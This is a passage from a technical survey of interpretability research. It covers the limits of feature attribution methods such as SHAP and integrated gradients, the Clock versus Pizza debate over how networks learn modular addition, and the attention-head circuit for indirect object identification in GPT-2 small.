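Models A and B show why. When the credit is 1, a test must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both models. The null hypothesis is true for A, so the specificity is at most $1 - p$. The alternative is true for B, so the sensitivity is at most $p$.

The general proof constructs a pair like this for any two behaviours one might want to distinguish. It fixes the behaviour near the input, then adjusts the function further away until the credit reaches a chosen value. Suppose a model must follow $3 - 2x$ above 0.5 and has slope $s$ below it. Its output at the baseline is $2 - s/2$, so the credit is $s/2 - 1$. A slope of 4 gives model B, a slope of 2 gives model D, and a slope of 22 would give a credit of 10. When the baseline is a distribution, the same adjustment changes the function's average over that distribution.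 When there are many features, the proof uses models that ignore all but one of them, so that completeness and linearity determine the credit.

This is a worst-case result, and networks that ignore all but one input are not typical, so positive credit might still mean a rising output in most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also worked out an average for a simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $n \geq 2$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. They take the input $x = 1$ and a baseline for which $\mathbb{E}[X^n]$ is between one half and 1. If the baseline also has a mean of zero, the credit is positive only when $a$ exceeds $1/(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n])$, which is more than 2. The output at $x = 1$ is rising when $a$ exceeds $1/n$, which is at most one half. The value of $a$ falls between these thresholds at least 28% of the time, and the credit is then negative even though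 the output is rising.

### Tests on trained networks

Training might still favour functions for which credit is a good guide, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and abalone age) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and drew 20 test examples. Average accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 80% to 100%.

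They asked two questions about each feature. The first, which they call recourse, was whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it would. The second, about spurious features, was whether changing the feature moved the output more than in 80% of comparison cases. To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of each example, moved the feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and ran the network on each copy. They then tried to predict the answers from the attribution, using its sign and size for recourse and its size alone for spurious features. For each method, they tried 40 cut-off values and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Guessing gives a diagonal line on this graph.

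SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with a baseline of each feature's minimum. Plain gradients, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, are more local methods. They did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks but not on others. On images, all the methods were comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough that the gradient at the input predicts the effect of larger changes well.

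The tabular results are more informative than the image results. The image experiment treated every pixel as a feature and sampled ten of them, but people who use a saliency map look at whole regions. A map could highlight the right object even if it were useless for predicting the effect of a single pixel.

Sarpong and Commey read the theorem as showing that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. But methods that give up completeness still come with no guarantee, as the mixed results for LIME and SmoothGrad show. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from the question instead. If someone wants to know what happens when a feature changes, they can change it and run the model, which is how the experiments established the true answers. That took 20 runs per feature, while the SHAP estimates for tabular data took about 50,000 runs per example because they averaged over 500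 sets of features and 100 background examples.

They also prove a guarantee for direct queries, provided the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the input. To find out whether a feature matters within a distance $\delta$, one tries $n$ random values and checks whether the output moves. This never raises a false alarm. If the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the interval, the probability of detecting it is

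$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The formula works because a function with limited slope needs a region of some minimum size to reach $\varepsilon$ and return to zero, and random values can land in that region. With $L = 1$, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. The theorem still applies to SHAP and integrated gradients when the slope is limited, because its counterexamples can have limited slopes too.

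### When an attribution does constrain the function

The theorem does not cover plain gradients because they do not depend on a baseline and are not complete. For any differentiable function, the gradient gives the effect of a small enough change in the input, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on it can detect without error whether the output responds to such a change. SHAP and integrated gradients lack this guarantee however small the change is, because their scores depend on the function's behaviour far from the input.

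Linear models are another exception. Feature $j$, with weight $w_j$, gets a credit of $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, where $x'_j$ is its baseline value, so dividing the credit by $x_j - x'_j$ gives the weight. The division matters because a feature with a weight of −2 and a value one unit below the baseline gets a credit of +2, even though raising its value lowers the output.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) extend this to nearly linear functions. They consider methods that are complete, linear in the broader sense, and give no credit to a feature that never affects the output. For a smooth function, the scores of any such method equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the function cause only small changes in the scores, the remainder is at most proportional to the function's greatest curvature. The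 scores are then a good guide to the slope when the curvature is small. It is not small in Model B, whose slope jumps from 4 to −2 at a single point.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how far an explanation narrows down the possible functions. They start with all the functions in a class that make the same prediction at the input, then keep only those that also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less able to fit random labels than the starting set. By this measure, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but informative about those whose gradients are bounded and change slowly. This is consistent with the guarantee for tiny changes, because a differentiable function can have any slope at one point and behave very differently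 a short distance away.

Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is still uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, even though it draws on much more of the input space. A SHAP value depends only on the function's overall average and on its values at inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep tree's predictions can change almost anywhere else without affecting either. SHAP is informative about trees of limited depth, but any reduction in how well the set of possible trees can fit random labels counts as informative, even one too small to help a loan applicant.

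Scores for many inputs can sometimes resolve questions that a single score leaves open. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. Model D shows that this inference can be wrong for a single input. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the contributions averaged in a Shapley value can also cancel out. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) goes further and constructs a function of two features that depends on the first, even though the first feature's SHAP value is zero at every point in the data.

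Their data points lie on a ring. Many of the combinations of feature values that SHAP evaluates fall off the ring, where the function can take values that hide the dependence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at all of these combinations as well as at the data points, the function does not depend on that feature anywhere among them. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the scores. The averaged scores are then sound evidence about one property of the function, whether it uses a given feature.

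Another remedy is to state, along with the score, the region in which the explanation stays valid and what a user may conclude from it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides an explanation put this information on a card. One example card advises a rejected applicant to build up savings of 100 German marks. It adds that larger savings would also work, but opening a checking account or changing jobs might alter the decision. An applicant assessed by model B would need this kind of warning.

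### Rankings that change when a model is retrained

A more recent impossibility result concerns a different use of SHAP, ranking features by their importance across a whole dataset. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider three requirements for such a ranking. It should be faithful, placing one feature above another whenever the model's scores do. It should be stable, meaning the same ranking applies to every model the training procedure might produce. And it should be complete, which here means that it orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up.

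Caraker and colleagues prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two possible models score a pair of features in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. The proof doesn't require the features to be correlated, but correlation is a reason to expect such models. In the extreme case, where a table contains the same income column twice, one model may use the first copy and another the second, with identical predictions on every row. Caraker and colleagues argue that random training will produce both orders when correlated features play symmetric roles in the data and the training procedure favours neither.

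The theorem nearly restates its premise, so its importance depends on how often retraining reverses a ranking. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. For one pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the order differed in 48% of model pairs. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 separately trained models and reporting ties where the averages do not separate the features.

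None of this makes the SHAP values wrong for any one model, as Caraker and colleagues say themselves. The two income models really are different functions, since they would disagree about an applicant whose two income entries differed, and SHAP correctly reports which copy each one uses. Their result is therefore separate from that of Bilodeau and colleagues, which applies to a single fixed model and needs no correlation. (Caraker and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both.)

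### From credit to function to algorithm

Inferring an algorithm from one attribution requires inferring the function from the credit, then the algorithm from the function. Neither inference is valid in general. Income can receive a credit of 1 whether the score rises or falls in response to the same change in income, and the three networks that return the larger of two numbers compute the same function in different ways.

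Users can narrow the first gap without looking inside the network. They can use an attribution to choose which feature to test, then run a few queries to see how the output responds, which is often all they need to know. The second gap remains however many queries they run.

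## Modular addition and the dispute over the Clock and Pizza algorithms

The three networks that return the larger of two numbers had known formulas. For a trained network, researchers have to work out the algorithm, and different teams can disagree about the same network. This happened with modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. On a 12-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 12. The networks in this dispute use 59 instead of 12. Each takes two tokens, $a$ and $b$, standing for numbers from 0 to 58, and produces a logit for every possible answer $c$. The right answer is $a + b \bmod 59$, the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 and 30 give 11.

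A network that adds two numbers modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so it is practical to tabulate its whole function. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 80% of the inputs and kept the ones that got all of the other 20% right. They concluded that the networks had learned at least two algorithms, which they called Clock and Pizza. Two papers from 2025, which share some authors, argue that the networks learn only one algorithm.

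### Two ways to add numbers on a circle

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The embedding of $a$ contains the point

$$E_a = (\cos wa, \sin wa), \qquad w = 2\pi k / 59$$

where $k$ is a whole number that training settles on. With $k = 1$ the numbers stand in order, as on a clock face, and with $k = 17$ each number is 17 places further round than the one before. Most networks have several circles with different values of $k$. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, offer an explanation for the circles. Spreading the answers over as many dimensions as possible would separate them slightly better, but a circle needs only two dimensions, and training penalises large weights. Circles are not universal, however. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had them, and the dispute is about those.

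Clock adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates:

$$\begin{aligned}
\cos w(a+b) &= \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb \\
\sin w(a+b) &= \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb
\end{aligned}$$

The result is the point on the circle that belongs to the sum. The network compares it with the point for each candidate $c$ by taking a dot product, which gives the logit

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

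This value is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier reported this algorithm in a transformer and attributed the multiplication to attention, which multiplies the information it copies by weights that also depend on the input.

Pizza averages the two points instead:

$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}, \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

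All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, at half the answer's angle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, and they add up to 1, which is at 30°. Their midpoint is at 15°, half of that angle. The pair 8 and 5 also adds up to 1, and its midpoint is on the same line but on the other side of the centre, at 195°. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.

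The network still has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, and a pair of ReLU units can produce an absolute value. The logit is then approximately

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour clock it is 0.71 for 8 and 5, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for 10 and 4, which are opposite each other. Every opposite pair has its midpoint at the centre, so Pizza can't distinguish 10 + 4 from 11 + 5. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but the factor can still fall to 0.03.

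Using several circles solves this problem, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. In one Pizza network with circles at $k$ = 17, 3 and 44, Zhong and colleagues found that the first circle alone gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, and all three together more than 90%. More circles also help Clock. On one circle, the logit of the closest wrong answer is 0.994, against 1 for the right one. If a Clock network added the logits from those three circles with equal weight, the right answer would score 3 and no other answer would score more than 1.94.

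### Half the credit for each number

Suppose we compute Shapley values for the correct answer's logit, replacing each absent token with a random number from 0 to 58. For one circle, this requires the following four outputs.

| Tokens present | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only $a$ | 0 | $0.21 \cos(w(a-b))$ |
| Only $b$ | 0 | $0.21 \cos(w(a-b))$ |
| Both | 1 | $\lvert\cos(w(a-b)/2)\rvert$ |

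The zeros for Clock arise because a random number makes every angle on the circle equally likely, so the cosines average to zero. In Pizza, a single known number has a small effect, because random partners close to it produce larger logits than distant ones, but the effect is the same for $a$ as for $b$. Averaged over the two orders, the tokens therefore add equal amounts, and each receives exactly half of the correct logit under both formulas. Adding more circles doesn't change this. The Shapley values confirm that the network uses both numbers equally, as expected for addition.

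Unlike the three networks for the maximum, Clock and Pizza compute different functions. They choose the same answer because Pizza's extra factor is positive and the same for every $c$, so it shrinks all the logits from a circle without changing their order. But the logits have different values and vary differently with $a$ and $b$, so evidence from inputs and outputs alone can separate the two formulas, provided it is more detailed than one score per token.

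### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues used two such measures to compare a pair of one-layer transformers. Model A has constant attention, which mixes the two tokens in fixed proportions and so cannot multiply them. Model B has ordinary attention. Both models compute every sum correctly.

The first measure, gradient symmetricity, is a form of input attribution. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for $c$ with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$, averaged over 100 random choices of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the similarity is 100%. In Clock, each number's coordinates multiply the other's, so the gradient for $a$ depends on $b$ and vice versa. Clock's formula gives a similarity of $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages to zero over all pairs.

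The second measure, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the standard deviation of these logits among input pairs $(a, b)$ with the same difference $a - b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation among all pairs. An exact Pizza network scores 0, because its correct logit depends only on the difference. For an exact Clock network the score is undefined, because all the correct logits are equal and both standard deviations are zero. In a real network the correct logits always vary a little, and the score approaches 1 if the variation is unrelated to $a - b$. A high score is therefore evidence against Pizza, but not specifically for Clock.

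| Measure | Exact Pizza | Model A | Exact Clock | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 0% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | undefined | 0.85 |

Model A is close to Pizza on both measures. Model B is clearly different, but its gradients are much more similar than Clock predicts.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Model A's logits with the two formulas directly. They first replaced its embeddings with a version that kept only one circle, a procedure they call circle isolation. Pizza's formula explained 99.2 to 99.3% of the variance in the logits, and Clock's explained 75.4 to 75.6%. The second figure may look like partial support for Clock, but it is not. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, generated artificial logits from each formula and found that either one explains 81% of the variance of the other.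 This follows from the average of $|\cos|$, which is $2/\pi$, and that of $\cos^2$, which is one half:

$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 0.81$$

So an exact Pizza network would make Clock's formula look about 80% right. Only the near-perfect fit of the other formula is informative.

Zhong and colleagues also examined a related network that adds the embeddings and passes the sum through two layers of ReLU units. For one of its circles, they found 44 first-layer units whose combined output follows the cosine of twice the midpoint's angle, as Pizza requires. Removing the ReLU from the second layer left the accuracy at 100%, so the first layer was doubling the angle. These results are evidence about the steps of the computation, which the two measures alone could not provide.

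Finally, they trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. As the share of ordinary attention grew, the scores changed abruptly from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and wider networks needed a larger share before they changed. Architecture did not fully determine which algorithm a network learned. After several attempts, they obtained a very wide transformer with ordinary attention that was a Pizza network by both criteria, scoring 99.5% on gradient symmetricity and 0.156 on distance irrelevance.

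### One procedure at a more abstract level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, start with what individual neurons compute. Across a wide range of architectures and training settings, they found that the input to a first-layer neuron's ReLU is close to

$$\cos(wa + \varphi_a) + \cos(wb + \varphi_b)$$

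where $\varphi_a$ and $\varphi_b$ are fixed angles, called phases. They call this a simple neuron. It is most active when $a$ and $b$ lie in particular stretches of its circle, and it raises the logits of the answers in a corresponding stretch.

Numbers that are neighbours on a circle can be far apart in ordinary counting. On the circle with $k = 17$ neighbours differ by 7, because 7 × 17 is one more than a multiple of 59. On the circles with $k = 3$ and $k = 44$ they differ by 20 and 4. If the right answer is 20, the five closest numbers on each circle are:

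- $k = 17$: 6, 13, 20, 27, 34
- $k = 3$: 39, 0, 20, 40, 1
- $k = 44$: 12, 16, 20, 24, 28

Only 20 appears in all three lists. McCracken and colleagues liken this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. Since 59 is prime and has no smaller divisors to use, they call the networks' procedure the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They prove that the number of circles needed to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number of circles in their trained networks grew at about that rate. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller divisors, the networks tended to use circles that correspond to exact remainders.

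They also replaced the values entering the neurons with the fitted formulas, and the networks still answered correctly in many of the settings they tried. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a close approximation could still omit something the answer depends on.

McCracken and colleagues do not deny that Clock and Pizza circuits might exist beneath the shared procedure. They compare that procedure to breadth-first search, a method of exploring a network of connections that programmers can implement with different data structures. They use "algorithm" to mean the strategy of the whole neural network, while earlier papers used it for the calculation on a single circle, so at this point both sides could have been right.

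### The same disc in both networks

In December 2025, the group made the stronger claim that even the circuits for single circles are nearly the same (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*). They collected all the first-layer neurons with the same $k$, recorded those neurons' values on all 3,481 inputs, and examined the shape that the resulting points form.

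Their argument depends on the phases of the simple neurons. If a neuron's two phases both equal $\varphi$, then

$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\varphi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\varphi$$

The group's values depend on $a$ and $b$ only through the two coordinates of $E_a + E_b$, which is twice Pizza's midpoint, so the points fill a flat disc however many neurons the group contains. If the two phases are unrelated, the group represents the positions of $a$ and $b$ separately. This takes four coordinates, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Simple neurons cannot produce Clock's intermediate result, a ring of summed angles, because it requires products of the coordinates.

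Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance of the group they examined, and the points formed nearly identical discs. A network that adds the embeddings before its hidden layer gave the same shape. A network that places the embeddings side by side, and so has separate weights for each, gave a torus, with about a quarter of the variance in each of four dimensions. The neurons of the Clock network were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close together on the circle, although Zhong and colleagues had treated dependence on the difference between $a$ and $b$ as the distinguishing feature of Pizza.

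To see whether the two published networks were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of the four types and recorded the pair of numbers that activated each neuron most. They compared the resulting distributions using a statistic that is zero for identical distributions and at most about 1.4. The two kinds of transformer differed by 0.02 to 0.03, depending on the details of the calculation, while each differed from the side-by-side networks by 0.17 to 0.21. They concluded that the Clock circuit is plausible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

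Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues qualify this slightly in their appendix. Some first-layer neurons also contain a term that depends directly on the sum $a + b$, the kind of term that Clock gets from multiplication, but only in transformers with ordinary attention. They describe the attention as a weak non-linearity, too weak to produce the term in every neuron. On this evidence, the Clock network is mostly Pizza, with a small addition of what Nanda and colleagues had described.

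The share of variance that something accounts for also does not measure how much the output relies on it. The last 1% could in principle affect the logits, and the replacement experiments only partly rule this out, since a network's logits can change while its answers stay correct. An earlier observation is also hard to reconcile with the new account. If the circle worked like a Pizza, Model B's accuracy after circle isolation should have varied with $a - b$, but it did not. This result is hard to compare directly with the analysis of neuron groups, because only circle isolation alters the network.

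### What the two measures had detected

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also recomputed gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance for their own networks. For gradient symmetricity they used all 59³ (about 205,000) combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$ instead of a random 100. The networks that add the embeddings and those that place them side by side scored near opposite extremes on both measures. The two kinds of transformer had overlapping scores on both measures. The researchers think the measures reflect whether the neurons' two phases are equal.

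The side-by-side networks best show that a network can come close to Clock's function without following Clock's steps. They have low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, so Zhong and colleagues' criteria would class them as Clock, and their final logits do come close to a true circle. But their first-layer neurons represent a torus, and the networks get from the torus to the circle through ReLU units, without using attention to multiply.

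However, the appendix's claim that the two kinds of transformer are very close under all metrics is too strong. Its tables give a distance of 0.21 for distance irrelevance but 0.77 for gradient symmetricity. The second figure is the smallest of the six distances between types of network on that measure, but the tables still label it a very strong difference. Ordinary attention does change how the logits respond to the embeddings, as Zhong and colleagues had found. The overlap between the two kinds of transformer is also unsurprising, since Zhong and colleagues had already reported a Pizza network with ordinary attention.

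The networks can differ in these gradients even though their discs are nearly identical. The discs show the neurons' values only for the 59 embeddings that the network uses. The gradients depend on how the network responds to small moves away from those embeddings, usually to points that don't represent any number.

The measures were therefore more reliable for excluding algorithms than for identifying them. Under Clock, the gradients for the two numbers generally differ. Model A's are almost identical, so it does not run Clock, and nothing published since has changed that conclusion. Model B's gradients differ, so it does not run an exact Pizza. But it could still be running Clock, a torus, a Pizza with some multiplication mixed in, or any other procedure with similar gradients. Zhong and colleagues drew this distinction for the first measure, writing that gradient symmetricity can be used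 to rule out Clock. Later work had to examine the neurons to overturn the inference from "not Pizza" to "Clock".

Researchers still use distance irrelevance in the same way. Sager and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 31 with more than ten learning rules, obtained scores between 0.97 and 0.99, and reasonably concluded that none of the networks ran Pizza. But those networks receive the two numbers side by side, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues would expect high scores from a torus, and the scores do not show how the networks combine the angles.

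### When two networks run the same algorithm

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Zhong and colleagues defined Pizza by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ in the output rather than by a particular circuit, because many circuits can produce that factor. Under this definition, whether a network is a Pizza is largely a question about its function, which input-level evidence can answer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues asked about an intermediate result, the contents of the first layer, while McCracken and colleagues asked about the strategy that combines all the circles. For networks like Models A and B, the answer depends on which of these one compares.

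| What one compares | Constant and ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| Chosen answers | Same |
| Logits and their gradients | Different, with some overlap |
| Shape of first-layer neuron groups | Nearly the same |
| Direct dependence on $a + b$ in the first layer | Only with ordinary attention, in some neurons |
| Strategy across all circles | Same |

The most abstract description is not always the best, since "adds modulo 59" describes every network that answers correctly. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is more specific, because it does not describe a network that memorised the 3,481 answers, but it does not distinguish networks that multiply coordinates from those that average points.

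*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses the word "interpretation" instead of "algorithm" to signal that whether two networks do the same thing depends on the chosen level of abstraction. Its experiments include transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sort the list first, in different ways, and two count duplicates. The paper's comparison method distinguished the individual designs, but it also gave the sorting designs an average similarity of 0.43 to one another, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. Whether two sorting networks count as doing the same thing therefore depends on how much similarity one requires.

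The order in which the numbers are arranged also affects what an analysis finds. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seem to use every possible frequency, unlike networks that add, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which one must raise 3 to get that number modulo 113. Multiplying two numbers means adding their powers, so the task becomes addition modulo 112. None of the 512 neurons responded mainly to a single frequency in the original order, but 496 did in the new one, where the embeddings had only four strong frequencies. Nguyen concludes that the network runs Clock on the logarithms, but allows that other networks may solve the task differently. Single-frequency neurons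 are equally typical of Pizza, so they show that the network turns multiplication into addition but not which of the two algorithms it uses.

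## Naming the recipient of a gift: tokens and attention heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers can list what a modular addition network does on every input, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that, even on a narrow task. One such task is to continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues it with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which attention heads produce this answer. They called the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical term for the recipient, and generated 100,000 sentences from templates with random names, places and objects. The recipient's logit was higher than the giver's in 99.3% of the sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

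### What the words contribute

Words such as "gave" and "to" make a name likely without favouring "Mary" or "John". Attributing the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", instead of the logit of "Mary" alone, removes that shared effect. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses such contrastive scores on several tasks, including this one.

The simplest contrastive score comes from replacing one word and running the model again. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the sentence is another example of the same task with John as the recipient, so the answer almost always switches to "John". If the second "John" becomes an unrelated name such as "Tom", no name occurs twice, and neither Mary nor John has an advantage on average over both orders of the two names. Compared with an unrelated name, the second "John" therefore gets credit for nearly all of the lead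 of 3.56.

The repetition of a name matters, not just the name itself. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the average lead fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They thought of this test after studying the model's internals, but they acknowledge that someone could have thought of it without doing so.

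These results suggest that the model favours the name that occurs only once, but they do not show how. It might count how often each name occurs and choose the rarest, or it might rule out the name just before "gave" and copy the one that remains.

### Finding the repeated name and copying the other

Wang and colleagues traced the answer backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only chosen paths through the network. They took a head's output from a sentence with three different names and inserted it only where that head feeds directly into a chosen receiver, holding the other heads at their original values. The first receiver was the logits, the next were the heads that affected the logits, and so on towards the input.

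The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. In the labels below, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to "went" |
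| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Affect the logits directly once the name movers are gone |

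The model detects the repetition in two ways. Duplicate token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. In the other route, a previous token head stores at "went" the information that the preceding word was "John", and an induction head at the second "John" uses that information to attend to "went". In ordinary text, induction heads help a model continue a sequence it has already seen, which here would mean predicting "went" after "John". In this circuit, their output serves as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads produce the pointer.

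The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the final word, "to". They put about half of their attention on the second "John" and pass information from it to the queries that determine where the name movers attend. This information has two parts, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences in which one or both parts pointed to the wrong name.

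| Message from the S-inhibition heads | Lead of "Mary" over "John" |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 |
| Name reversed | 1.77 |
| Position reversed | −0.99 |
| Both reversed | −3.16 |

The two effects are nearly additive. The lead is roughly $2.31P + 0.99T$, where $P$ is 1 when the position is right and −1 when it is reversed, and $T$ is the same for the name. If the model uses a pointer to "John", reversing the pointer should reverse the answer, and it does. This is evidence about the steps of the computation as well as where it happens.

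The name movers then copy the recipient's name, to which they give an average of 59% of their attention. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this keeps the model from being overconfident. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general rule. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it counteracts a tendency to repeat "love", which makes "war"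 more likely. Keeping only this mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The head makes those predictions more accurate overall, so its negative score on this task is a side effect of a useful rule.

### How much the circuit accounts for

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. The first, faithfulness, is how closely the circuit matches the whole model's performance when every head outside the circuit is set to its average output on three-name sentences. The circuit's lead was 87% of the model's, a difference of 0.46. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup heads, came within about 0.1 of the model's lead, so faithfulness gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

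The second criterion, completeness, requires the circuit and the whole model to behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. They did when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, tests that the 13-head circuit failed. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original lead. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

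Minimality, the third criterion, requires every head to make a difference in at least one version of the circuit. All 26 passed, but the smallest effects were about 1% of the original lead. The tests also left the MLP layers running normally. Removing every MLP layer except the first made the model prefer the wrong name, so the 87% depends partly on MLP layers that are not in the circuit.

This founding study used a model that is tiny by current standards, and later work suggests that one circuit may not cover every sentence. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2's circuits for individual sentences fall into groups that depend strongly on which name comes first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), which traces sparse features, gives a reason. In "When John and Mary went to the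 store", the name movers can find Mary through a feature that marks a name following "and", but this doesn't work when Mary comes first.

The three-name baseline also causes patching to miss parts of the model that contribute to both the task and the baseline sentence, as *Information Flow Routes* (2024) points out. The findings don't fully carry over to other models either. In Gemma-3-4B, a much larger and newer model, *Test, then Route* (2026) found that the strongest name-moving head recovered only 27% of the effect of swapping the names. *Same behavior, different mechanism* found that the smallest set of heads that can switch the answer differs even between GPT-2 small and models of the same design trained from other random seeds.

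### Adding up the paths

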